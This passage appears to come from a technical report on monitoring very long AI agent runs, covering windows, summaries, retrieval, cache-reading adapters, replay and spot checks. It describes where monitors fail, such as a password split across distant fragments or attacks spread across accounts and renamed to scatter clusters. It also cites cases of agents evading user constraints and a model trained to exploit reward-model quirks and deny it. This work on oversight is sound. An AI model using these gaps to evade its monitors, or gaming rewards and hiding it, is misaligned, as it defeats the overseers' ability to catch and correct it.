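If s is smaller than W, neighbouring windows overlap, and the monitor is certain to see every sufficiently short passage whole. To work out how short, take the last window that starts at or before the first token of the passage. The passage begins at some position r in that window. This position is at most s, because otherwise the next window would already have started. A passage of L tokens ends at position r + L − 1, so it fits if r + L − 1 ≤ W. In the worst case r equals s, which gives

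L ≤ W − s + 1.

With s = 24,000, every passage of up to 8,001 tokens lies wholly inside some window. A passage of 8,002 tokens fits in no window if it starts on the last token before a new window, because the old window leaves out its last token and the new window leaves out its first.

The monitor needs ⌈(N − W)/s⌉ + 1 windows to cover N tokens, and it reads each token about W/s times. The table gives the figures for a million tokens and W = 32,000.

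| Step s | Longest passage sure to fit | Windows | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (no overlap) | 1 | 32 | 1.00 million |
| 24,000 | 8,001 | 42 | 1.33 million |
| 16,000 | 16,001 | 62 | 1.98 million |
| 8,000 | 24,001 | 122 | 3.90 million |
| 1,000 | 31,001 | 969 | 31.0 million |

This guarantee covers only what the monitor reads, and the monitor can still misclassify it. False alarms add up over windows as they do over tokens. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window becomes about 34 percent per run of 42 windows, so the operator should again set the threshold from the highest score in each harmless run.

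Cutting an agent's run at fixed positions can separate a command from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a system that judges the quality of recorded agent runs and tries to avoid such cuts. Once a piece reaches a minimum length, the system cuts at the first step that a rule marks as safe. If no safe step comes before the maximum length, it cuts at the maximum.

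The guarantee does not cover evidence that spans more than 8,001 tokens. If an agent writes two fragments of a password half a million tokens apart, no window contains both, and each window may look harmless. The monitor could read every pair of windows together, which would put any two short fragments into one prompt. But 42 windows form 861 pairs, so the monitor would have to read about 55 million tokens. To catch three fragments, it would have to read 11,480 triples, or about 1.1 billion tokens.

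### Running notes

Carrying notes from piece to piece takes much less compute. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor that receives the user's request, a summary of the run so far and the next excerpt. The monitor updates the summary and scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour has been up to that point.

A language model that reads an output in pieces and keeps notes is a one-pass monitor whose working memory is ordinary text. Notes of 2,000 tokens hold at most about 34,000 bits, so by the INDEX bound they can't preserve 50,000 unpredictable findings, however well the monitor writes. The real capacity is far smaller because readable prose uses those bits inefficiently.

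A sensible summary also leaves out a meaningless-looking string that an agent stores in a variable, even if the string later turns out to be half a password.

Repeated rewriting loses details even when the monitor did write them down. Suppose a detail has a 98 percent chance of making it into each new version of the notes. A detail from the first of 42 pieces must survive 41 versions to be there when the monitor reads the last piece, and the chance of that is only about 44 percent.

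Agents manage their own memory in similar ways. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes the common method, in which an agent reads until its context window is full, summarises what is relevant and continues. The agent in *AgentBrew* (2026) instead writes a separate summary of under 500 words for each step and keeps the three latest steps in full. It never rewrites the old summaries, so they don't lose detail over time, but after 1,000 steps they can total nearly 500,000 words. A monitor that used this method would eventually have to read its own notes in pieces.

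### A tree of summaries

A monitor can also summarise each piece separately, then summarise groups of those summaries, and repeat this until one summary is left. If each higher summary combines up to seven lower ones, 42 pieces take three levels. A detail then passes through three summaries instead of 41. If each summary has a 98 percent chance of keeping the detail, it has about a 94 percent chance of reaching the final summary.

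However, a monitor that uses a tree reads each piece without knowing what the others contain. If two related fragments are in different pieces, both must be kept separately before any step can compare them, even though neither looks important on its own. With running notes, if the monitor has kept the first fragment, it has that fragment available when it reads the second in the original text.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a two-level tree that Anthropic used to monitor for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer, which Anthropic launched in October 2024. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a monitor can tell them apart only by looking at the overall pattern.

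At the first level, a model summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records the user's intent and any real-world effects. At the second level, a model combines up to hundreds of summaries, usually from one user, into a report that assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. Staff use the harm level to decide which reports to review, then read the cited originals and a random sample of others. Staff can use the citations to recover details that the summaries left out, but only for the reports they review.

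Anthropic told the summariser to flag harms beyond those on its list, and the summariser flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. This flexibility is an advantage over a probe or classifier trained on fixed categories.

Staff also compared first-level summaries with the originals. They judged 96 percent accurate enough to assess harm and 98 percent sufficiently complete, though a summary needed to be only "mostly" complete to pass, which allows minor omissions. Sumers and colleagues give no miss rate for the whole system. A sample of typical summaries also can't show how often a summary drops a detail that matters only in combination with another.

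### Looking up earlier passages

A monitor with read-only access to the log of the run it watches can keep short notes and retrieve the original wording when needed. OpenAI built this kind of memory for Astra in its coding tool, Codex, because each summary of earlier work can leave out details. Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes don't contain.

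Retrieval works only if the search finds the right passage. *SagaScale* (2026) tested models on questions about full-length novels. Nearly all did better when they could search repeatedly and build on earlier results than when they could search only once. Giving a model the entire book could beat both methods, but only if the model could handle the length. Most models with million-token windows lost accuracy on longer books, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception.

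A model answering a question about a novel can use the question to decide what to look for, but a monitor often has no question to start from. If an agent restates an audit finding, the monitor can search for the module's name. If a password is split between two variables, a search for the whole password would find nothing, but when the program joins the variables, the monitor can look up where each one got its value.

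### Monitoring whole agent runs

After the split-password incident, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far, not just single actions. It looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI re-ran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on the machine if the command hadn't timed out. OpenAI published no miss rate or false alarm rate and didn't explain how the monitor handles runs longer than its context window.

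Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, measured how whole-run monitoring changes with length. They used a benchmark in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays what she owes her friends. They padded the runs with harmless email and file searches to reach lengths of more than 50,000 tokens, and inserted one of four violations:

- a payment to an address one letter away from the authorised one
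- a payment to the wrong person after the agent looked up who held a certain role
- a forbidden transfer of $9,500, split into three payments of $3,100
- a payment from a budget category that the user had ruled out.

Each harmful run had a nearly identical harmless twin. The baseline monitor read the whole run and rated its suspiciousness from 1 to 5, using a general prompt about concerning behaviour. The proposed *ledger* monitor used two calls. The first read the whole run and filled in a form with the relevant facts, and the second rated the run from the form alone. The researchers measured the *suspicion gap*, the average rating of harmful runs minus the average rating of harmless ones.

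With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the baseline's gap shrank to about zero above 50,000 tokens, while the ledger's gap stayed above 1.5 for most violations. But the ledger improved results on all seven Claude models tested only for the budget violation, and the weakest model, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex tasks.

Yang and colleagues blame the baseline's failures on overload from long inputs, but some of their results don't fit that explanation. The baseline was poor at detecting the role and budget violations at every length. Haiku 4.5 refused to assess the split transfers in every run below 40,000 tokens but in only 80 to 87 percent of the longer ones, apparently because it took the task for a request to help with money laundering.

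The ledger also had an advantage unrelated to length, because its first prompt named the exact rule to check. For three of the violations, the form included a verdict of "pass" or "fail", and the second prompt told the judge to treat a "fail" as highly suspicious. The form for split transfers only listed the payments, and the judge sometimes rated these cases too low.

Naming the rule in the prompt can by itself make a monitor much more accurate. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine language models to spot answers of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. Telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised their average accuracy from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. A more specific prompt might also have improved Yang and colleagues' baseline. But an operator can name only the violations it has thought of.

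The ledger doesn't save memory either, since its first call still reads the whole run. A monitor could fill in the form window by window and merge the results. This would suit a list of payments well, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it.

Extraction can introduce errors. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that collects facts about healthcare software from web pages, with a supporting quote for each. The model spliced together separate bits of text in 6% of quotes when it reported one fact per call, and in 15% when it reported four to seven. An ordinary program compares every quote with the page and repairs the spliced ones. A monitor could check its notes against the record in the same way, with almost no computation. This would catch false quotations but not omissions.

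### Evidence spread across accounts

An attacker can split a harmful task between many conversations, so that no single output contains enough evidence. Xu states the limit for a monitor that reads one transcript at a time:

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

Accuracy here is the average of two rates, the share of harmful transcripts the monitor blocks and the share of harmless ones it approves. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of transcript differ statistically. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If every conversation in an attack looks like ordinary engineering work, TV is close to 0, and even a perfect monitor does little better than guessing.

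*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that combines evidence from different accounts. It handles each new request as follows.

1. An ordinary language-model monitor scores the request, together with its conversation so far, for suspicion.
2. An embedding model turns this context into a vector, such that similar contexts get similar vectors. The system compares it with the centre of every existing cluster.
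3. If one centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. Each cluster also keeps a list of suspicious contexts, without duplicates.
4. If the request looks suspicious enough by itself, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a second monitor reads it alongside the most suspicious related contexts and decides whether to refuse it.

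Step 2 takes about d × M multiplications, where M is the number of clusters and d is the length of each vector. Comparing the request with all N earlier contexts would take d × N. Only a few requests reach step 4, so the added delay is negligible for about 99 percent of traffic.

The researchers hid attacks on cybersecurity exercises among harmless coding and web conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

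| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

Clusters helped in both settings, but both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic. A false alarm rate of 1.47 percent means about 400 refusals among 27,200 harmless conversations, which is more than the 272 harmful conversations in the stream. With a looser threshold, the clustered monitor caught 85 percent of attacks at a false alarm rate of 4.30 percent, while the standard monitor caught as many only at 9.01 percent.

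The stored state is compact, but it grows in proportion to the number of clusters, so it has no fixed limit. The method also depends on the embedding model to recognise related requests. In tests over two months, attackers could scatter one attack over several clusters by renaming files or changing their vocabulary. Brown and colleagues responded by letting each request draw on a group of nearby clusters. Ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters for too long and caused false alarms, so the final version passes on only the most suspicious requests.

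The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across conversations, including repeated jailbreak attempts that it wasn't designed to catch. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after a few thousand tokens of earlier text. An operator monitoring a million-token run would still need windows, notes or retrieval to produce something useful to store in the clusters.

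## Reusing the model's cache and recomputing activations

A language-model monitor can check a million-token output by adding a question to the cache that the watched model already holds while it works. This saves the monitor from rereading the text and building a second 328 GB cache. If the operator has already cleared the cache, the monitor can rebuild what it needs by replay from the 4 MB token record. Neither method needs a stored activation record, but reading the cache can make the monitor less accurate, and replay takes about as much computation as the original run.

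### Attaching a question to the cache

In the simplest version, the operator appends a question to the output, such as whether the model broke a rule, and the model answers using its own cache. These answers are often poor. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions with hints, then asked the models whether their answers would have changed without the hints. The replies reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.80, while monitors trained for the task reached 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

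Ordinary training would make the existing cache useless, because it changes the weights that produce keys and values. This is true even of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid the problem by keeping the adapter switched off until the question begins. For token t, each adapted part of the model computes

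h′ = (W + m_t × (α/R) × BA) h,

where h is the vector that enters this part, W is the original weight matrix, and A and B are the two trained matrices. R, the rank, is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α is a scaling constant. The switch m_t is 0 for every token before the question and 1 from the start of the question onwards. Oldfield and colleagues use a rank of 1, so A is a single row and B a single column. In the running example, such an adapter would have about 2.8 million weights and take up 5.6 MB.

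Their monitor works as follows.

1. The model handles the whole interaction with the adapter off and fills its cache as usual.
2. The monitor appends a message with a special trained token and a yes-or-no question.
3. The adapter switches on at the special token. The question's tokens attend to the keys and values of the interaction, at every layer.
4. The monitor compares the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" to get a score.

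The question can't affect the earlier cache, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Greenewald and colleagues prove this for transformers. *Glance* (2026), which describes a system for ranking search results, includes a check on a small model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. All 48 stored arrays were bit-for-bit identical with and without the adapter. But a recurrent layer overwrites its state with every token, so the monitor has to run its question on a copy of that state.

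*Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) uses a similar adapter and points out that training it changes only how the monitor reads the cache and can't add information to it. The operator also has to keep the monitor's question and verdict out of the model's later context. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) delete both from the conversation before the next turn.

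### What a question costs

Suppose the monitor adds a question of 30 tokens after a million tokens of output. In the running example, the question's keys and values take 9.8 MB. Each question token needs about 70 billion multiplications for the weights. Attention adds 2 × 8,192 × 80, or 1.31 million, for each earlier token, so about 1.31 trillion per question token. The whole question takes about 41 trillion multiplications. An ordinary LoRA monitor would first have to process all million tokens with its adapter on, which takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, more than 17,000 times as many.

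Running a monitor every 10,000 tokens would add only about 0.3 percent to the run's computation. Several monitors can also share one cache, each with its own adapter and question.

In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) built this kind of sharing into vLLM, a widely used program for running models. With 16-token answers, their adapters finished up to 58 times faster than ordinary LoRA adapters that had to recompute the context. The first token came more than 100 times faster.

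The 9.8 MB of working memory doesn't include the 328 GB cache, which the operator will normally want back when the run ends.

### What the monitor loses by leaving the cache alone

An ordinary LoRA adapter processes the earlier text, so it can learn to produce keys that make signs of misbehaviour easier to find. An adapter that switches on later must use the keys the original model produced. How much this limitation matters varies between studies.

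Greenewald and colleagues found little difference in performance between cache-reading adapters and ordinary LoRA adapters. On 3,282 prompts from datasets not used in training, their cache-reading jailbreak detector missed 13.7 percent of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.3 percent. The ordinary LoRA detector missed 10.2 percent, with a false alarm rate of 1.1 percent. On seven other tasks with four models, neither kind of adapter was consistently better.

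Dietz and colleagues found a much larger gap. They tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit quirks of a reward model (a model that scores responses during training) and to deny doing so. The quirks are invented, so an outside reader has little chance of recognising them in the text. Dietz and colleagues trained adapters to review the model's responses and end with a verdict of "pass" or "fail".

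| Reviewer | Training responses from | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, text only | none | 53.9% | 1.7% |
| Adapter on throughout, context recomputed | ordinary model | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Adapter on throughout, context recomputed | tested model | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Adapter on afterwards, cache reused | ordinary model | 22.0% | 8.5% |
| Adapter on afterwards, cache reused | tested model | 3.4% | 22.0% |

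The adapters that recomputed the context were right in 96 percent of cases, compared with 85 to 87 percent for those that reused the cache. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the question, so the exact gap is uncertain. Both versions that reused the cache still did much better than the ordinary model given only the text.

None of these studies tested a cache of a million tokens. The question's tokens attend to the earlier text, so dilution could be a problem, as it was for attention probes. A cache-reading monitor may be less affected because it has many layers and attention heads. Oldfield and colleagues leave this question open.

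### What replay needs

A monitor that relies on replay needs a record of everything that influenced the activations:

- the token numbers of everything the model read and wrote, including the system prompt, tool results and formatting tokens
- the weights, any adapters that were active, and settings such as the precision of the numbers
- any changes that someone made to the activations during the run.

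Recomputing activations requires the saved tokens, not just the text, because the same text can correspond to different tokens. It also requires the model's weights, which take 140 GB in the running example, but one copy is enough for every run of that model version.

An experiment by Oldfield and colleagues illustrates the last item. They added a random vector, with either a plus or a minus sign, to one activation inside Qwen3-14B. The text contained no trace of the sign, but their cache-reading monitor could identify it. The monitor would not be able to identify the sign from a replay of the tokens alone, because the replay would not contain the added vector.

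An operator needs a random seed only to repeat the sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The operator could store the prompt and a seed and generate the output again, but recording the tokens avoids the risk that the new output will differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same output, even when the model always picks its most likely token. A single different token changes the context for everything after it.

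Replay runs every token through the model's layers again. This takes the same 7 × 10¹⁷ multiplications as the original run, so replaying every run would roughly double the total computation. Replay is much faster than generation, though, because all the tokens are known and the chips can process many at once. At 200 trillion multiplications per second, a realistic rate for an H100, the example takes about one hour of chip time. Six H100s, just enough to hold the weights and the cache, would finish in about ten minutes. A probe that reads layer 40 needs only the first 40 layers, which halves the computation. An operator can also avoid most of the computation by replaying only the runs flagged by a monitor that needs less of it.

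### Why replayed activations differ slightly

Computers round numbers after adding them, so the order of addition can change the result. BF16, a common two-byte format, keeps eight significant binary digits. Just above 256 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258. Chips usually keep running sums at a higher precision, which makes real differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

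The order depends on how the software divides the work. A server normally processes requests from several users together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that different batch sizes make the software split long sums differently. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason the same prompt can produce different outputs. Other causes include different chips, different software, and how the software divides a long prompt.

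Some models send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In these models, a tiny difference can change which expert processes a token, which then has a larger effect. According to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of expert can also depend on other users' tokens in the same batch.

Replay changes the order of addition even on the same machine, because it processes many tokens at once while generation processes them one at a time. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generating from a cache with recomputing the full text at every step, using the two-byte format FP16. The relative rounding error averaged about 0.036 percent and didn't grow with the length of the text, but the two methods eventually produced different text for every question tested. With four-byte numbers (FP32), the chosen tokens no longer differed.

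Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested replay more directly. A 14-billion-parameter model worked on 200 science questions and was stopped partway, after 1,025 to 5,080 tokens. Lorup kept the live cache, built a second one by replaying the same tokens in a single pass, and let the model continue from each. In BF16, the continuations differed in 166 of the 200 cases. Twenty answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but these changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point. In FP32, none of the continuations differed. When Lorup swapped the caches in cases where the continuations had differed, each continuation followed the cache it was given.

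These differences probably matter less for monitoring than for generation. When a model continues a text, small differences grow because one changed token leads to others. A monitor that scores a recorded text doesn't generate anything further, so a small change in the activations should usually cause a small change in the score, which would matter mostly for cases close to the threshold. Neither study tested monitors, but an operator who plans to score replayed runs can reduce the risk by calibrating the threshold on replayed runs.

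### Making replay exact

Replaying one token at a time can remove the difference between the recomputed cache and the original. Lorup got an exact match this way in 12 out of 12 cases, on one machine with the same batch size. But this is slower than processing many tokens at once.

Another solution is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, but it is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests, only one of which required reproducible output. Switching the whole batch to this kind of software cut throughput by 56 percent, to about 415 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster software but processes prompts separately and pads the batches to a standard shape, so the order of addition stays the same. DeepSeek-V4's developers also use reproducible computation, partly for debugging.

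Some methods use less compute but make only the tokens reproducible. *CoRun* describes one called MarginGate, which does a careful check only when the model's top two choices for the next token are so close that rounding could change which one it picks. Such methods are less useful for a monitor, which already has the tokens and needs the activations.

Exact replay also makes it easy to check that a record came from the stated model, which is the purpose of *DiFR*. A checker that uses the same model, software and type of chip can require identical results. If the chips or software differ, it has to allow some numerical tolerance.

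### How much the original computation adds

Replay reproduces the original context almost exactly, but an operator may have kept only the text, without its formatting or system prompt. Oldfield and colleagues measured how much accuracy a monitor loses when the context changes.

The experiment used posts from an online forum in which people ask whether they behaved badly. A model had to answer A or B after reading a hint about what the user thought. Whenever the model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers had also run the model without the hint, so they could check each prediction.

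They trained and tested separate monitors on the original context and on three altered versions. One version paraphrased the prompt, another put the entire conversation into a single message, and the third added a system prompt saying the conversation was a replay. A simple baseline used only how strongly the model had preferred its answer in the original run. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five training runs.

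| Context the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer preference only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Monitors on the original context outperform those on the strongest altered context by 0.004 to 0.014. The gain is smallest for Gemma-4-12B, where the uncertainty range includes zero. Losing the formatting therefore reduces performance only slightly here, as long as the words stay the same and the operator retrains the monitor for the new format. The study doesn't show how a monitor trained on original caches would perform on altered ones.

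The advantage was often larger on posts where paraphrasing changed what the model would have answered without the hint. All the methods did worse on these posts, which made up 13 to 17 percent of the test cases. The monitors on the original context still had the highest average for every model, while the baseline's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other posts.

In a second task, an agent reviewed a code change with a planted note saying that a human had already approved it. For the two models tested, the original context again scored about 0.01 higher than the strongest altered one. But on Gemma-4-12B, the simple baseline scored slightly higher than the trained monitor (0.82 against 0.80).

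The "original" monitors in these tests read replayed caches. To justify this, Oldfield and colleagues compared live and replayed caches on Qwen3-14B, matching the attention software, batch size, software versions and precision, and found almost identical performance over five training runs. This is encouraging for replay, but the test was easy. The model answered with a single token, with written reasoning turned off, so even the live cache came almost entirely from processing a prompt in one go. The differences Lorup found were in caches built up by generating long passages. Oldfield's conversations were also short, limited to 4,096 tokens in the forum task and 6,144 in the code task.

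### Checkpoints

If the model's state is saved partway through a run, a monitor can inspect a passage near the end by replaying from that point instead of from the start. How much memory such checkpoints save depends on the type of model.

A recurrent model keeps all its information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. If this state takes 50 MB, saving it after each of a million tokens would take 50 TB. If the operator saves it only after every 1,000th token, the 1,000 checkpoints take 50 GB, and the monitor can reach any token by replaying at most 1,000 steps. In general, for an output of n tokens, √n evenly spaced checkpoints leave at most about √n steps to replay.

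A monitor may also need to read a run backwards, for instance to trace where a suspicious value came from. It can restore the last checkpoint, replay the block after it while storing every state, read those states in reverse, and then repeat this for the previous block. If a run of n tokens is split into blocks of k tokens, the monitor stores n/k checkpoints and up to k states from the current block. The sum n/k + k is smallest when k is √n. Chen, Xu, Zhang and Guestrin used the same idea in 2016 to train deep networks with less memory. This required about one additional forward pass.

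Repeated halving uses even less memory. The monitor stores the state at the middle of the run, works through the second half, then returns to the start and works through the first half. It works through each half by splitting it again in the same way. This needs memory for about log₂ n checkpoints. Each of the log₂ n levels of halving replays half of the run, for a total of (n/2) × log₂ n steps.

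| Method for reading a million tokens backwards | Memory for states | Steps replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 50 TB | 0 |
| Save every 1,000th state and one block | 100 GB | about 1 million |
| Repeated halving | 1 GB | about 10 million |
| Restart from the beginning every time | 50 MB | about 500 billion |

Saved states also make it possible to rewind a prover, which some proof systems require.

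A transformer has no such fixed-size state. To restart the running example after 700,000 tokens, a monitor needs the keys and values of all 700,000, which take 229 GB. Each cache contains all the earlier ones, so the monitor only needs to save the complete 328 GB cache, which works as a checkpoint at every position. To recover the activations of any token, the monitor runs that token through the model again and lets it attend only to earlier entries. This takes a quarter of the memory needed to store all activations (1.31 TB). With a cache as compact as the one reported for DeepSeek-V4, it would take about 1/200. In both cases, memory grows in proportion to n rather than √n.

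To go through all the activations once, the monitor can replay the run one layer at a time, because all the tokens are already available. It computes one layer's keys and values for the whole text (4.1 GB), uses them to update every token's activation (16.4 GB), and discards them before starting the next layer. This needs about 20.5 GB of working memory instead of 328 GB and adds no extra multiplications. Probes can score each layer's activations as they are computed.

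### Recomputing in very little memory

In theory, a monitor can do without the 20.5 GB as well. To compute a token's activation at layer 80, it needs the layer 79 activations of that token and all earlier tokens. It can compute these one at a time, adding each to the running sums for attention and then discarding it. It computes each layer 79 activation from layer 78 activations in the same way, and so on down to the tokens themselves.

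For each layer, the monitor holds only one set of running sums, a few vectors and a position at any moment. In the running example this takes about 8 MB, not counting the weights and the token record, which it can read but not change. But it recomputes the same activations so many times that the recursion takes more than 10³⁶⁰ steps for the last of a million tokens.

This recursion explains why a machine can evaluate a fixed-size transformer with "log precision" using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Log precision means that the number of bits per value also grows with that logarithm. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that circuits of fixed depth, made of gates that count their inputs, can compute everything these transformers can, and earlier results show how to evaluate such circuits in logarithmic memory. For any fixed number of layers, the time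 is polynomial in the text's length, but in the recursion the exponent grows with the number of layers.

In 2025, Ryan Williams proved a more general theorem, that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard theoretical model of a computer, can run in memory proportional to √(t log t). The best earlier bound, from the 1970s, was t/log t, which is only slightly less than t. Williams splits the computation into blocks and treats it as a tree in which each block's result depends on a few earlier ones. He then applies a method by Cook and Mertz that evaluates such trees while using the same memory for many values at once.

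If we treat the 7 × 10¹⁷ multiplications of the running example as about 10¹⁸ steps and ignore constant factors, √(t log t) is about 8 billion bits, or 1 GB. That is more than the transformer recursion needs, because Williams's theorem doesn't exploit the layered structure of a transformer. The theorem also covers other computations, such as a program that an agent wrote and ran for hours. But the running time can grow exponentially with √(t log t), so nobody could use this method to replay such a program.

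### Borrowing memory that is already full

Cook and Mertz's method builds on catalytic computing, which Buhrman, Cleve, Koucký, Loff and Speelman introduced in 2014. A catalytic machine has a small amount of free memory and a large amount that is already full of other data. It may change that data while it works, but it must restore every bit by the end, whatever the data was.

It isn't obvious that memory that is already full can be useful. Suppose the machine must multiply x = 3 by y = 2 and has one free register, which contains 0. To hold x and y, it can only borrow two registers that contain 7 and 5.

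1. It adds the product of the borrowed registers, 7 × 5, to the free register, which now contains 35.
2. It adds x to the first borrowed register, which becomes 10, and subtracts the new product, 10 × 5, from the free register. This leaves −15.
3. It adds y to the second borrowed register, which becomes 7, and adds the product 10 × 7. This gives 55.
4. It subtracts x from the first borrowed register, which returns to 7, and subtracts the product 7 × 7. This leaves 6.
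5. It subtracts y from the second borrowed register, which returns to 5.

The free register now contains x × y = 6, and the borrowed registers are back to their original values. The method works for any starting values because their contributions cancel. However, the machine has to produce x and y twice, once to add them and once to subtract them. If x and y are also results of such calculations, the repetitions multiply at every level of nesting.

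Buhrman and co-authors proved that a catalytic machine with logarithmic free memory can decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Nobody knows whether an ordinary machine with logarithmic memory can do this. A monitor would face the same problem when checking whether a secret could have reached a network connection through a long chain of program steps. In practice, the monitor could mark the steps it had already visited. This takes 125 kB for a million steps, so there would be little reason to borrow memory.

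A monitor could, in principle, borrow the 328 GB of memory that holds a model's cache. But the model couldn't use the cache until the monitor restored it, and a crash before then would leave it corrupted. The monitor would also need permission to write to the cache, so read-only access wouldn't be enough. It would have to treat the contents as whole numbers, because floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, and adding a number and then subtracting it may not restore the original value. The monitors built by Oldfield, Dietz, Greenewald and their colleagues use neither catalytic computing nor Williams's simulation.

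## Random spot checks and compact records of activations

Replaying a run takes about as much computation as producing it, so an operator with many runs may replay or reread only a random part of them. The chance of catching a bad part this way depends mainly on how common bad parts are.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose a fraction f of all positions in a record is bad, and a checker recognises a bad position whenever it looks at one. A position can be a token, a command or an entire run. One random check misses with probability 1 − f, so k independent checks all miss with probability

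(1 − f)^k.

If a fraction f of positions are bad, the monitor needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) random checks to find at least one bad position with 95 percent probability. This is about 3/f when f is small.

| Bad positions in a million | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 100 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
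| 1 | 950,000 | 990,000 |

The last row assumes that the monitor never checks the same position twice. With 299 checks, it has a 0.03 percent chance of finding a single bad token in a million. Some proof systems avoid this problem by encoding a computation so that one error affects many positions.

The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of the material that is bad, not on its size, so 299 checks work as well for a billion positions as for a million. Spot checks therefore save the most reading on large collections of runs. They save less within a single run, because a language model needs the surrounding text to judge a token, so each check must cover a whole piece of the run. If a million-token run consists of 1,000 pieces and ten of them are bad, the monitor has to read about 260 pieces, or a quarter of the run.

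A real checker also makes mistakes. If it recognises a bad position with probability c, the chance of missing everything rises to (1 − fc)^k. With f at 1 percent, a checker that misses half of the bad positions needs 598 checks instead of 299. This assumes its misses are independent, but a checker that can't tell half a password from a random string will miss it every time.

False alarms can increase the number of checks needed even more. If the checker wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless positions, 299 checks produce at least one false alarm in 95 percent of harmless runs. The operator could instead raise an alarm only above a certain number of flags. Keeping both the miss rate and the false alarm rate at 5 percent then takes about 1,600 checks, which produce about 16 flags in a harmless run and 32 in a bad one. The operator could also use a slower, more accurate checker to recheck each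 flagged position.

### Keeping a random sample of a stream

A monitor with lookup can choose its random positions after the run has ended, but a one-pass monitor has to decide whether to keep each item as it arrives, often without knowing how long the output will be. Reservoir sampling still lets a one-pass monitor keep a uniform random sample of k items.

1. The monitor stores the first k items.
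2. When a later item arrives, the i-th in the stream, the monitor keeps it with probability k/i.
3. If it keeps the item, it overwrites one of the k stored items, chosen at random.

Every item ends up in the sample with the same probability, k/n, where n is the number of items. Item i enters with probability k/i. The next item overwrites it with probability k/(i + 1) × 1/k = 1/(i + 1), so item i stays with probability i/(i + 1). Multiplying the probabilities of staying through item n gives i/n, so item i is in the final sample with probability k/i × i/n = k/n.

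In the running example, a reservoir of 299 tokens with their activations at all 80 layers takes 392 MB, compared with 1.31 TB for the full record. A simpler method, Bernoulli sampling, keeps each item with a fixed probability. Woodruff and Zhou point out that the sample size is then random, whereas a reservoir has a fixed size.

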